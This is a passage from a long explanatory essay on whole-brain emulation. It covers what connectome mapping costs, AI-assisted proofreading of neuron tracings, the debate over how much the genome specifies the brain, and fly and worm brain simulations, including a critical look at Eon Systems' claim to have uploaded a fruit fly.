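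Moving data is harder than doing the arithmetic. In a model spread over thousands of chips, neurons on one chip must constantly send signals to neurons on others. The supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times the memory, and the links between chips have improved more slowly still. When researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs in 2024, their program ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, though they save less when many neurons fire at once.

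Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least for models of this kind. Asimov Press points out that even 1980s hardware was fast enough to run the worm's neurons. Researchers still lack the data to set each neuron's properties correctly.

### What would the map cost?

The first worm connectome, which researchers traced by hand and published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, including preparation, imaging and correction. At that price, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than the US federal government spends in a year.

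A 2023 study by the research charity Wellcome provides a check on the mouse figure. According to Asimov Press, the study estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing, would cost $7–21 billion. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) cites another $800 million from the same study for aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically. The total is therefore about $8–22 billion, of which proofreading makes up roughly 86–95%. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labor at about 100,000 person-years.

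The zebrafish price gives the low end of this range, but mammalian neurons probably cost more to reconstruct than those of a fish larva because they are larger and have longer, more complicated branches. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, whereas a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Even at $10 an hour, 40 hours of work costs $400, and labs that hire a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000.

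Long branches are hard to trace because a single mistake can send the tracing into the wrong cell. An axon one millimeter long crosses 50,000 images if the slices are 20 nanometers thick. If the software made one mistake in every 10,000 images, it would make five along that axon on average, and it would trace fewer than 1% of such axons correctly from end to end. To get 95% of them right, it could make no more than about one mistake per million images. Missing or damaged slices make that accuracy harder to reach.

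Still, multiplying 40 hours by 70 million neurons would overstate the work, because the 40 hours are for the local branches of a pyramidal neuron in the cortex, one of the hardest cells to trace. Many of the mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years come to less than three hours per neuron.

Researchers have barely begun this work in mammals. By 2025 they had fully proofread about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in the best-studied cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. In a human sample of about the same size, they had finished around 100 of 16,000.

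### How AI made tracing cheaper

In early work on the fly brain, tracing a neuron by hand took about 11 hours. Software now does most of the tracing. Neural networks learn from examples that people have traced, then identify which voxels belong to the same cell. A flood-filling network, for instance, starts at a point inside a neuron and repeatedly extends the shape into neighboring voxels until it reaches the membrane.

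The results still contain mistakes. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether language models can correct split errors, in which the software breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, in which it joins parts of different neurons. Newer tools try to catch both before a person has to check the results.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, generates many ways to assemble fragments into neurons. A second network then examines a larger region to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, on high-quality images, this let proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. Asimov Press gives the rate as 67,200 cubic microns per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 3,300 person-years instead of 100,000. At the labor costs implied by the Wellcome study, it would cost between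 $230 million and $690 million, or $3 to $10 per neuron. These estimates assume that PATHFINDER works as well across a whole brain as on the images its developers used, which nobody has shown yet.

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections that proofreaders had already made to a map of a male fly's nervous system. They estimate that the program could deliver 90% of the value of guided proofreading at 20% of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons by itself, which would have taken a person four years. These attachments raised the share of connections that the map accounts for by only 1.3 percentage points, so the remaining fragments seem to add less and less.

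Progress reported in 2026 has been more gradual than PATHFINDER's leap. The tracing method in *Probe-EM* (2026) needs no additional training and cut manual proofreading time by a third. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the male fly map, which Google and Janelia had made with other partners, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the map took ten years and covers the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

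Some researchers in the field are pursuing smaller projects rather than larger brains. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 map of a female fly's brain. In The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he describes a plan to use the same kind of microscopy on many smaller projects for researchers who lack access to it.

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron a random combination of proteins, which works as a barcode. Its researchers then swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show the details. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 262,144 possible barcodes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so E11 will need more proteins to give each one a different barcode. In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five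 years at a hundredth of the current cost. Payne works on the method at E11, so the prediction partly reflects the organization's goals.

Making a human map affordable would take more than better tracing. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at Wellcome's prices imaging alone would cost $550–820 billion, even if proofreading were free. Imaging it within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Payne expects light microscopes to do the imaging at a tenth of the cost, and Asimov Press estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent to bring the total down to about $1 billion.

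The cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen 165-fold since the worm's brain was mapped, so these figures don't show that mapping a human brain is impossible. But neuroscientists may spend billions of dollars to get only a partial description of a mouse brain, whereas DeepMind got the rules of Go for free.

### Does a small genome mean a simple brain?

Kurzweil thinks that a list of connections makes the brain look more complicated than it is. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes one of four forms, so it can be recorded in two bits per pair, or 6 billion bits in total. That is 750 megabytes, roughly 1/600,000 the size of the list of synapses. Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated in the essay for Edge that it would compress to 23 million bytes. In 2010 his estimate was 50 million. A person grows from this genome, so Kurzweil concludes that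 the brain's initial design must be compact too. In his account, the genome sets up processes that begin with partly random wiring, which organizes itself as the person encounters the world.

In August 2010 a press report presented this as a plan to simulate the brain with a million lines of code. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools and the conditions for using them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact. Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Those bytes do not reveal that RHEB activates one group of proteins and has the opposite effect on another. Biologists had to find that out by experiment. (Myers also complained that nobody could predict how a protein folds. AI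 programs can now do this for most proteins, but predicting everything a protein does in a cell is another matter.)

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), answered that there is no brain that hasn't interacted with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and the brain's language areas need exposure to language. The body is also part of the brain's environment.

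Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, objected more generally that if a process starts with a small amount of information and later interactions add more, measuring the initial amount doesn't show how complex the result can be. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information is in the games that run on it.

Information theory gives each side part of what it wants. A process with no randomness and no outside input cannot produce something whose shortest description is much longer than that of the process and its starting point together. Any additional information has to come from somewhere. In Myers's example it comes from the programmers who wrote the games, so the example works well for experience but does not show that development creates information by itself. For a brain, the limit is roughly

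brain ≤ genome + egg cell and its surroundings + experience + chance

where each term stands for the length of its shortest description. Kurzweil's figure covers only the first term. Novella's examples show that the third matters even for the brain's basic organization, and Kurzweil himself relies on chance for much of the wiring.

How much the missing terms matter depends on the goal. Much of the 460 terabytes may record accidents, such as which of several similar neighbors an axon happened to reach. Someone building a typical human brain could perhaps set such details at random. But researchers copying a particular person's brain would have to measure them, because that person's memories may depend on them. Kurzweil also argued that the cortex repeats one basic module about a billion times. Myers and Novella both accepted that there is repetition but answered that the copies differ in shape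 and connections, and that these differences matter.

The worm suggests that a compact description of a nervous system doesn't make it easy to understand. Its genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 megabytes, which is around 3,500 times the length of its list of connections, so there is no gap of the kind Kurzweil describes. The full description of its wiring is short, yet neuroscientists have taken decades to explain parts of what the worm does.

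AlphaGo Zero also grew from a short description. A page of rules, a training program and some random numbers determined every parameter of the finished network. DeepMind could find those parameters only by running the training, which it could do because it had the exact rules. To produce a brain from its short description in the same way, researchers would have to simulate a growing embryo and then a childhood, and nobody has the rules for either.

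We also can't estimate how long the recipe will take to find from a limit on its length. There are about 10⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different programs of 25 million bytes, the size that the 2010 press report gave for the brain's share of the genome. As with the deck of cards, that number alone does not make the search hopeless, since engineers don't try programs at random. But the limit on length doesn't support Kurzweil's date of around 2030 for reverse-engineering the brain.

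## What does a map of the brain's wiring leave out?

Nobody has a rulebook for the brain, so people who model one have to infer its rules from measurements. The connectome is the most complete measurement they have, but it is closer to a drawing of the board than to the rules. It shows which neurons can affect each other directly, as the grid shows which points are neighbors, but not what those effects are.

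### What electron microscopy shows and misses

Electron microscope images show the outline of each neuron and the places where it forms synapses. Researchers turn these images into a table with a row for each neuron that sends signals and a column for each neuron that receives them. Each entry is the number of synapses from the row's neuron to the column's neuron. Most entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons never touch. In the fly, a typical connection has fewer than ten synapses, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, but the strongest has more than 2,300. The highest number reported between two worm neurons is 41.

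These numbers don't show whether a connection excites the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, or inhibits it. That depends on the chemical the synapse releases and on the receptors that detect it. Glutamate mostly excites neurons in mammals, but some fly neurons use it to inhibit others. Software can often predict the chemical from fine details in the images. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little about receptors, or about the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires.

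Kyllmann and Keesey (2026, *Connectomes*) point out in a review of fly research that the number of synapses is also an imperfect guide to a connection's strength. Two synapses that release a lot of a chemical may have more effect than ten that release a little.

Some neurons also pass electric current directly to each other through gap junctions, channels that join their membranes. The 2024 map of the fly's brain omits these electrical synapses because finding them requires sharper images. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder warns that some pairs of neurons have both chemical and electrical synapses, so a map of the chemical ones alone misses many parallel routes.

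Neuromodulators are harder still to map because they drift away from where they are released and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Around dawn, for example, certain cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes gap junctions and changes how cells throughout the retina respond. This switches the eye from night vision to day vision. A map of the retina's neurons and chemical synapses would look the same before and after this switch.

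Most connectomes also contain little information about glia, the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey note that one type, the astrocyte, actively regulates how synapses transmit signals and change.

Even a perfect list of synapses would not show how each neuron responds to its input. One neuron may fire steadily, while another fires only in a burst after being inhibited. In one experiment, researchers used a computer to make two crab neurons inhibit each other, though the two normally have no synapses between them. The neurons began firing in alternation. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses, or the amount of a single current in the cells, made the rhythm much faster or slower, even though the wiring stayed the same.

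A connectome records the brain's connections at a single moment, so it doesn't show how they change with experience. Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at Janelia, told The Transmitter that it seems odd to build models that ignore this change, which to her is "what makes a brain a brain."

### Why researchers also need recordings

Recordings of neural activity can supply some of what the map lacks. A modeler who knows that neuron A connects to neuron B can record both in a living animal, then adjust the connection in the model until the simulated B responds as the real one does. The modeler can then test the model against recordings that weren't used to fit it.

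But no recording yet captures every spike in a whole brain. The closest attempts, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the nervous system in the worm. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain. These recordings use fluorescent molecules that detect the calcium entering an active neuron, and usually capture between 1 and 30 images per second, too few to separate individual spikes. Electrodes can detect every spike, but only from a few hundred to a few thousand nearby neurons. Newer sensors that respond to voltage are fast enough to detect spikes and have recorded tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, though only for short periods.

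The recordings are also brief, and many require the animal's head to be held still. In one of the largest worm studies, researchers imaged about 60 freely moving animals for 16 minutes each. A worm lives for about two weeks, so each recording covered less than a thousandth of its life. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that act as neuromodulators.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect connectomes of large brains to become feasible long before full recordings of their activity, because researchers can spend years imaging a preserved brain, whereas a living one has to survive the measurement. They recommend mapping and recording the brains of small animals to learn how structure determines activity, then using that knowledge to fill gaps in the data from mammals. Nobody knows yet how well findings from a worm or a fly will apply to mammals.

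### The worm after forty years

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of how useful a connectome is because researchers have had one for it since 1986. John White and colleagues assembled that first map from parts of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male.

The map soon helped biologists explain how the worm reacts to a light touch. They killed chosen neurons with a laser and watched which worms stopped responding. A healthy worm speeds up when touched on the tail, and this response depends on sensory neurons called PLM. These form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but only one of those classes is essential for the response. PLM connects to it through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions. Without the laser experiments, biologists would have had little reason to pick out those four connections from the map. By 2013 they had found a function for more than 60% of the worm's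 neuron types, but they still didn't know what most of the connections did.

Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton University then directly measured how signals travel through the worm by stimulating neurons in the head one at a time and recording how the others responded, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. In 2023 they published results from 113 worms, covering two-thirds of all possible pairs of neurons. Neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to respond to each other. But a model based on the connectome failed to reproduce the overall pattern of responses, and many neurons responded without a direct connection to the stimulated neuron.

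Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that many neurons release, explain some of these responses. The group studied mutant worms that could not release them normally and found weaker responses between the pairs of neurons most likely to communicate this way. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and in another map from 2023, its neurons have more neuropeptide links on average than synaptic ones.

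A later study by the same group suggests that the wiring is informative, but only once recordings have supplied some of the missing settings. The researchers trained a new model on part of their activity data and allowed signals to travel only along connections found in the real worm. The model predicted the remaining responses, including those between neurons with no direct connection, apparently because signals could travel between them through several other neurons. It did poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction.

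Several teams have tried to build a working model of the worm. OpenWorm, launched in 2011, simulates its neurons, muscles and body and can produce basic crawling. Scientists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body, which moves toward attractive chemicals in a realistic zigzag. Its developers could check only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. They searched for synapse settings that made the network's overall activity look right.

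A third project left out the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

None of these models meets the requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation, and none of the worm simulations they reviewed includes neuropeptides. One difficulty is that modelers may have to combine one worm's wiring with another's activity and a third's electrical measurements, even though as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The worm's body also bends as it crawls, which makes its neurons hard to follow. Before researchers introduced a way to color-code the cells in 2021, they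 often couldn't tell which neuron they were recording.

No single laboratory has all the skills needed to measure the brain's wiring, activity, chemistry and behavior and combine them in one model. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest creating an institute to do this. Their suggestion seems sensible, since several of the obstacles come from poor coordination and none from the number of neurons.

### Different settings, same behavior

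Even if researchers could record every neuron in a circuit at once, they might be unable to work out the circuit's settings. A very small circuit shows why.

A sensory neuron S excites a motor neuron M directly. S also excites a third neuron, I, which inhibits M. Each neuron fires at a rate equal to the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. If S fires s times per second, M's rate is

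M = d·s − a·b·s

where d is the strength of the direct connection from S to M, a is the strength of the connection from S to I, and b is how strongly I inhibits M. Whenever d − ab = 1, M fires at exactly the same rate as S. That is one equation with three unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. The table gives three of them, with S firing 10 times per second.

| Circuit | d | a | b | Rate of I | Rate of M | Rate of M with I silenced |
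|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

All three have the same wiring diagram, and someone who records only S and M can't tell them apart. Recording I as well identifies B, but every neuron in A still fires at the same rate as its counterpart in C, whatever S does. Only an intervention can distinguish A from C. If researchers silence I, M's rate doubles in A and rises fivefold in C. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly conclude that passive recordings of real nervous systems often cannot determine a model's parameters.

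The best-known evidence that real circuits work this way comes from crabs and lobsters. A cluster of around 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, moves the animal's stomach, and part of it produces a steady rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. In a 2004 study, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated this rhythm with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. They accepted a circuit only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within the normal range found in recordings from 99 lobsters. Nowotny and Rabinovich later examined the study critically in *Models Wagging the Dog*.

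Across the 452,516 circuits that passed, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in the real animal. But almost 98% of all the circuits failed, so the settings have to suit one another to produce a rhythm. A strong synapse in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere.

Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is the right tool for this problem. A simulated circuit that works is not evidence that any animal uses it. Measurements from real animals have since strengthened the conclusion. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important properties vary two- to sixfold between animals. The crabs' rhythms persisted through large changes in temperature and acidity. The hidden differences between animals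 appeared only when conditions became extreme enough to disrupt the rhythm, much as silencing I reveals the difference between circuits A and C.

Newer models also show that circuits with very different parameters can behave alike. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* selected simulated circuits whose rhythms had nearly the same timing, yet seven of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits have far more adjustable properties than their output has features, so many combinations of those properties must lead to the same result.

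Fournier, Alonso and Marder found that their model of the stomach rhythm tolerated changes to its synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels (*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, 2025). This is awkward for connectomics, because electron microscopy shows synapses but not ion channels. However, the result comes from one small model, and other circuits may differ.

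Many sets of values can produce a similar rhythm, which makes some goals easier and others harder. An engineer who wants such a rhythm needs only one set that works. A researcher emulating a particular crab needs that crab's values, because another set might match its behavior today but fail when the water warms. A scientist explaining the rhythm must find what all the working circuits have in common.

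### How much can the wiring reveal?

Neuroscientists have argued for years about what a wiring map leaves out. In 2012, Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the question at Columbia University. According to The Transmitter, Seung argued that a full map could reveal the brain's computations, including those behind perception and memory. Movshon answered that someone could know every connection and still not understand how electrical signals become thought and behavior. The following year, Marder and Cori Bargmann published a commentary asking what else researchers would need to measure. Without dismissing connectomes, they argued that each wiring diagram allows many possible circuits, and that neuromodulators help determine which one is active.

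In worms, a sensory neuron called ADL responds to a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the source, while its gap junctions help draw worms together. A wiring map doesn't show which of these opposite behaviors will prevail.

The strongest evidence for Seung's side comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from the fly's connectome. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, and that between any two types, a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the map.

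To find those numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings from flies. They repeated the training 50 times, producing 50 models with the same wiring but different settings, and compared the predictions with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where it was known. They also identified the fly's two main families of motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5.

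The models needed more than the wiring map. When the researchers kept the map but set the unknown numbers at random, the models still predicted responses to brightness well but poorly predicted which direction of motion a neuron prefers. When the researchers removed the information about which connections excite and which inhibit, even the brightness predictions got worse. The map doesn't include that information, so it had come from studies of chemicals and receptors.

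The training also required knowing what the circuit is for. Biologists have spent decades studying how flies detect motion, so the team could choose a sensible objective. For most parts of most brains, nobody could choose one with the same confidence.

Even with the right wiring and the right task, the 50 models gave different results. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in a real fly. It preferred upward motion in some models, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The upward models performed best, but their average error was less than 0.4% below that of the downward models. This is the same problem as with circuits A, B and C. Here, recording from that one cell type is enough to rule out the wrong models, and the remaining models also correctly predict the responses of two of its input neurons.

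Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because neurons connect to so few of their possible partners. They tested this on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, treating each as a brain with known wiring and unknown settings. When the networks had 10% of all possible connections, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. Adding even rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. Real brains are sparsely connected, which favors this approach. But the model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and detecting motion is only one of the things a fly's visual system does.

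*Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) tested wiring-based predictions more broadly by recording from 43 cell types in the fly's visual system. The predictions were accurate for some properties, such as the orientation of the edges a neuron responds to, but surprisingly poor for others, including the size of the area of the visual field it responds to. Larger neurons did not respond to larger areas, although many models assume they do. Cell types that shared inputs did not necessarily respond alike, either.

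This is compatible with the fly vision model, which was tested mainly on motion and brightness, but it suggests that the model's success on those properties may not extend to others. Currier and Clandinin also found that a neuron's few strongest inputs have a disproportionate effect on its responses, so future models may improve by giving those inputs more weight.

Some predictions from wiring have passed a harder test because they were made before the experiment. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's connectome to argue that three types of Dm3 cells help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed this. They also describe two kinds of neurons that the map showed to be wired as mirror images of each other. This suggested that the fly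 switches between two visual pathways depending on how aggressive it is, and experiments supported the idea. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in Nature Methods, takes such results as proof that researchers can already predict function from structure. That is fair for particular circuits, but Currier and Clandinin's results show that researchers can't yet predict a neuron's responses in general this way.

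Most connectomes have also left out how the nervous system connects to the body. A map published in Nature in June 2026 covers the brain and nerve cord of an adult female fly and identifies which muscles and organs many of the neurons serve. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that the researchers simulated how signals spread through the network to estimate how much each neuron influences others. Sensory neurons in a body part had the most influence on the neurons that control that part. Weaker long-range connections linked these local loops, and the central brain seemed to have only a modest effect on them.

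If this is right, much of the fly's behavior may not need detailed instructions from its brain, and a model of the brain alone would miss much of what controls the animal. But researchers calculated the influence scores from the wiring, and they still have to test the loops in living flies. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard who worked on the map, finds it puzzling that the fly's cognitive regions affect behavior so much through such weak connections. Weak connections may still be important, since the worm's escape from a touch on the tail depends on a link of only four synapses.

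## How far have attempts to recreate a brain got?

The fruit fly's brain is the largest that researchers have simulated using its measured wiring. In a virtual body, the simulation can start feeding and grooming, but it needs other software to walk. Models of mouse and human brains have many more neurons, but researchers had to estimate most of the connections because nobody has measured them.

### A fly's brain as a running program

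Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain. They took 127,400 neurons and their connections from it and gave every neuron the same two equations, which neuroscientists call a leaky integrate-and-fire model:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from other neurons. Input pushes v away from rest, and v then leaks back with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and v returns to −52 mV. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each receiving neuron by

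w = ± 0.275 mV × number of synapses

The sign is plus if the sending neuron excites others and minus if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues assigned the signs using software predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.

Suppose one spike reaches a resting neuron through 100 excitatory synapses. The neuron's g jumps by 27.5 mV but fades so quickly that v rises by only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV needed to fire. If two such spikes arrived together, v would rise by about 8.7 mV and the neuron would fire.

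Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the values in these equations from earlier studies. They adjusted only the 0.275 mV, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). No neuron in the model fires without input, so to run an experiment they made selected sensory neurons fire at random moments and watched the activity spread.

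Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled them. The model also predicted, to the researchers' surprise, that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully block the response to strong sugar. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When the researchers activated the neurons with light in living flies, they found both predicted effects.

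Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in a fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the table of connections alone, one would expect both groups to excite that neuron. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would excite it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's input, but nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

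### What does the accuracy figure measure?

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% of them held. Some accounts give the model's accuracy as 91%, and others give it as 95%.

Most of these predictions came from a single experiment. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neurons, one at a time, and noted whether the fly extended the part of the proboscis that MN9 lifts. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. In an announcement that appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, Eon Systems, a startup that later used the model, said the model predicted motor behavior with 95% accuracy. That figure may come from this experiment.

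Only 14 of the 106 types made flies extend the proboscis, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 87%. The model did better, identifying 10 of the 14 with one false positive. On the other 58 predictions, it was 84% accurate.

The predictions are also coarse, mostly concerning whether a neuron responds or is needed for a behavior. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total, so the feeding tests provide little evidence about the rest of the brain.

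Some of the errors have clear causes. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect, so the model missed a cell type that seems to start feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a cell type that appears to need neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model's results also depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

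### Eon's fly gets a body

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the demonstration worked. The team, which included Shiu, had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. When the simulated fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. In a repeating cycle, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds.

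Eon compares those few neurons, which control the body, to a car's steering wheel and pedals. One sets the walking speed, two steer, and others start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's model has no nerve cord. Instead, slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The connectome therefore influences when the simulated fly walks and where it turns, but not how it coordinates its six legs. Eon's team also chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity affects the body.

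The video shows a lot of visual system activity, which comes from the fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

The simulated fly can't learn because the strength of every connection in its brain is fixed. It doesn't get hungry either. Eon lists internal states and hormones among the features the simulation largely lacks.

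Even supporters of brain emulation objected to the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body already programmed to walk and groom can turn almost any signal, including random noise, into fly-like behavior. So the video is poor evidence that the brain model works. The foundation wants researchers to compare the model's internal activity with that of living flies. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees, but by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body.

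Eon's own explanation is much more modest than Andregg's announcement. In it, the company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behavior. Eon did connect a brain model and a body model in a working loop, which is useful engineering. But to support the claim of an upload, it would have needed to show that the model behaves like a fly for the same internal reasons, and the demonstration didn't test this.

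### Can the wiring control a body by itself?

Later in 2026, researchers used newer maps that include the nerve cord, so they could follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from a wiring map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept Shiu's parameters and did not train the network. They first tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven worked as they do in real flies. A signal generally got through if the pathway supplied at least 2% of the receiving neuron's input.

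They then put the network into the NeuroMechFly body and let 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for 32 odor sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18%.

Minnick and colleagues also added a simple form of learning, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's center for odor memory. Trained flies turned away from an odor they had previously approached. The researchers had to adjust the network to make this learning specific to one odor. With the wiring taken directly from the map, any odor activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5–10% in real flies, and different odors produced nearly the same pattern. Cutting the strength of one class of synapses to 15% of its original value brought the activity close to the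 normal range.

In November, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the simulation and found an explanation other than the fly's wiring for the difference between 95% and 18%. Minnick and colleagues had written a rule that slows the legs on the side where the odor is stronger, which turns the fly toward the source. The network affected this rule through one number, the valence, which represents how attractive the odor is. Muñoz Arias switched off the rule in some tests and fixed the valence at 1 in others.

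| Version of the rebuilt simulation | Odor sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Real wiring, odor rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Random walk | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, valence fixed at 1 | 22.9 |

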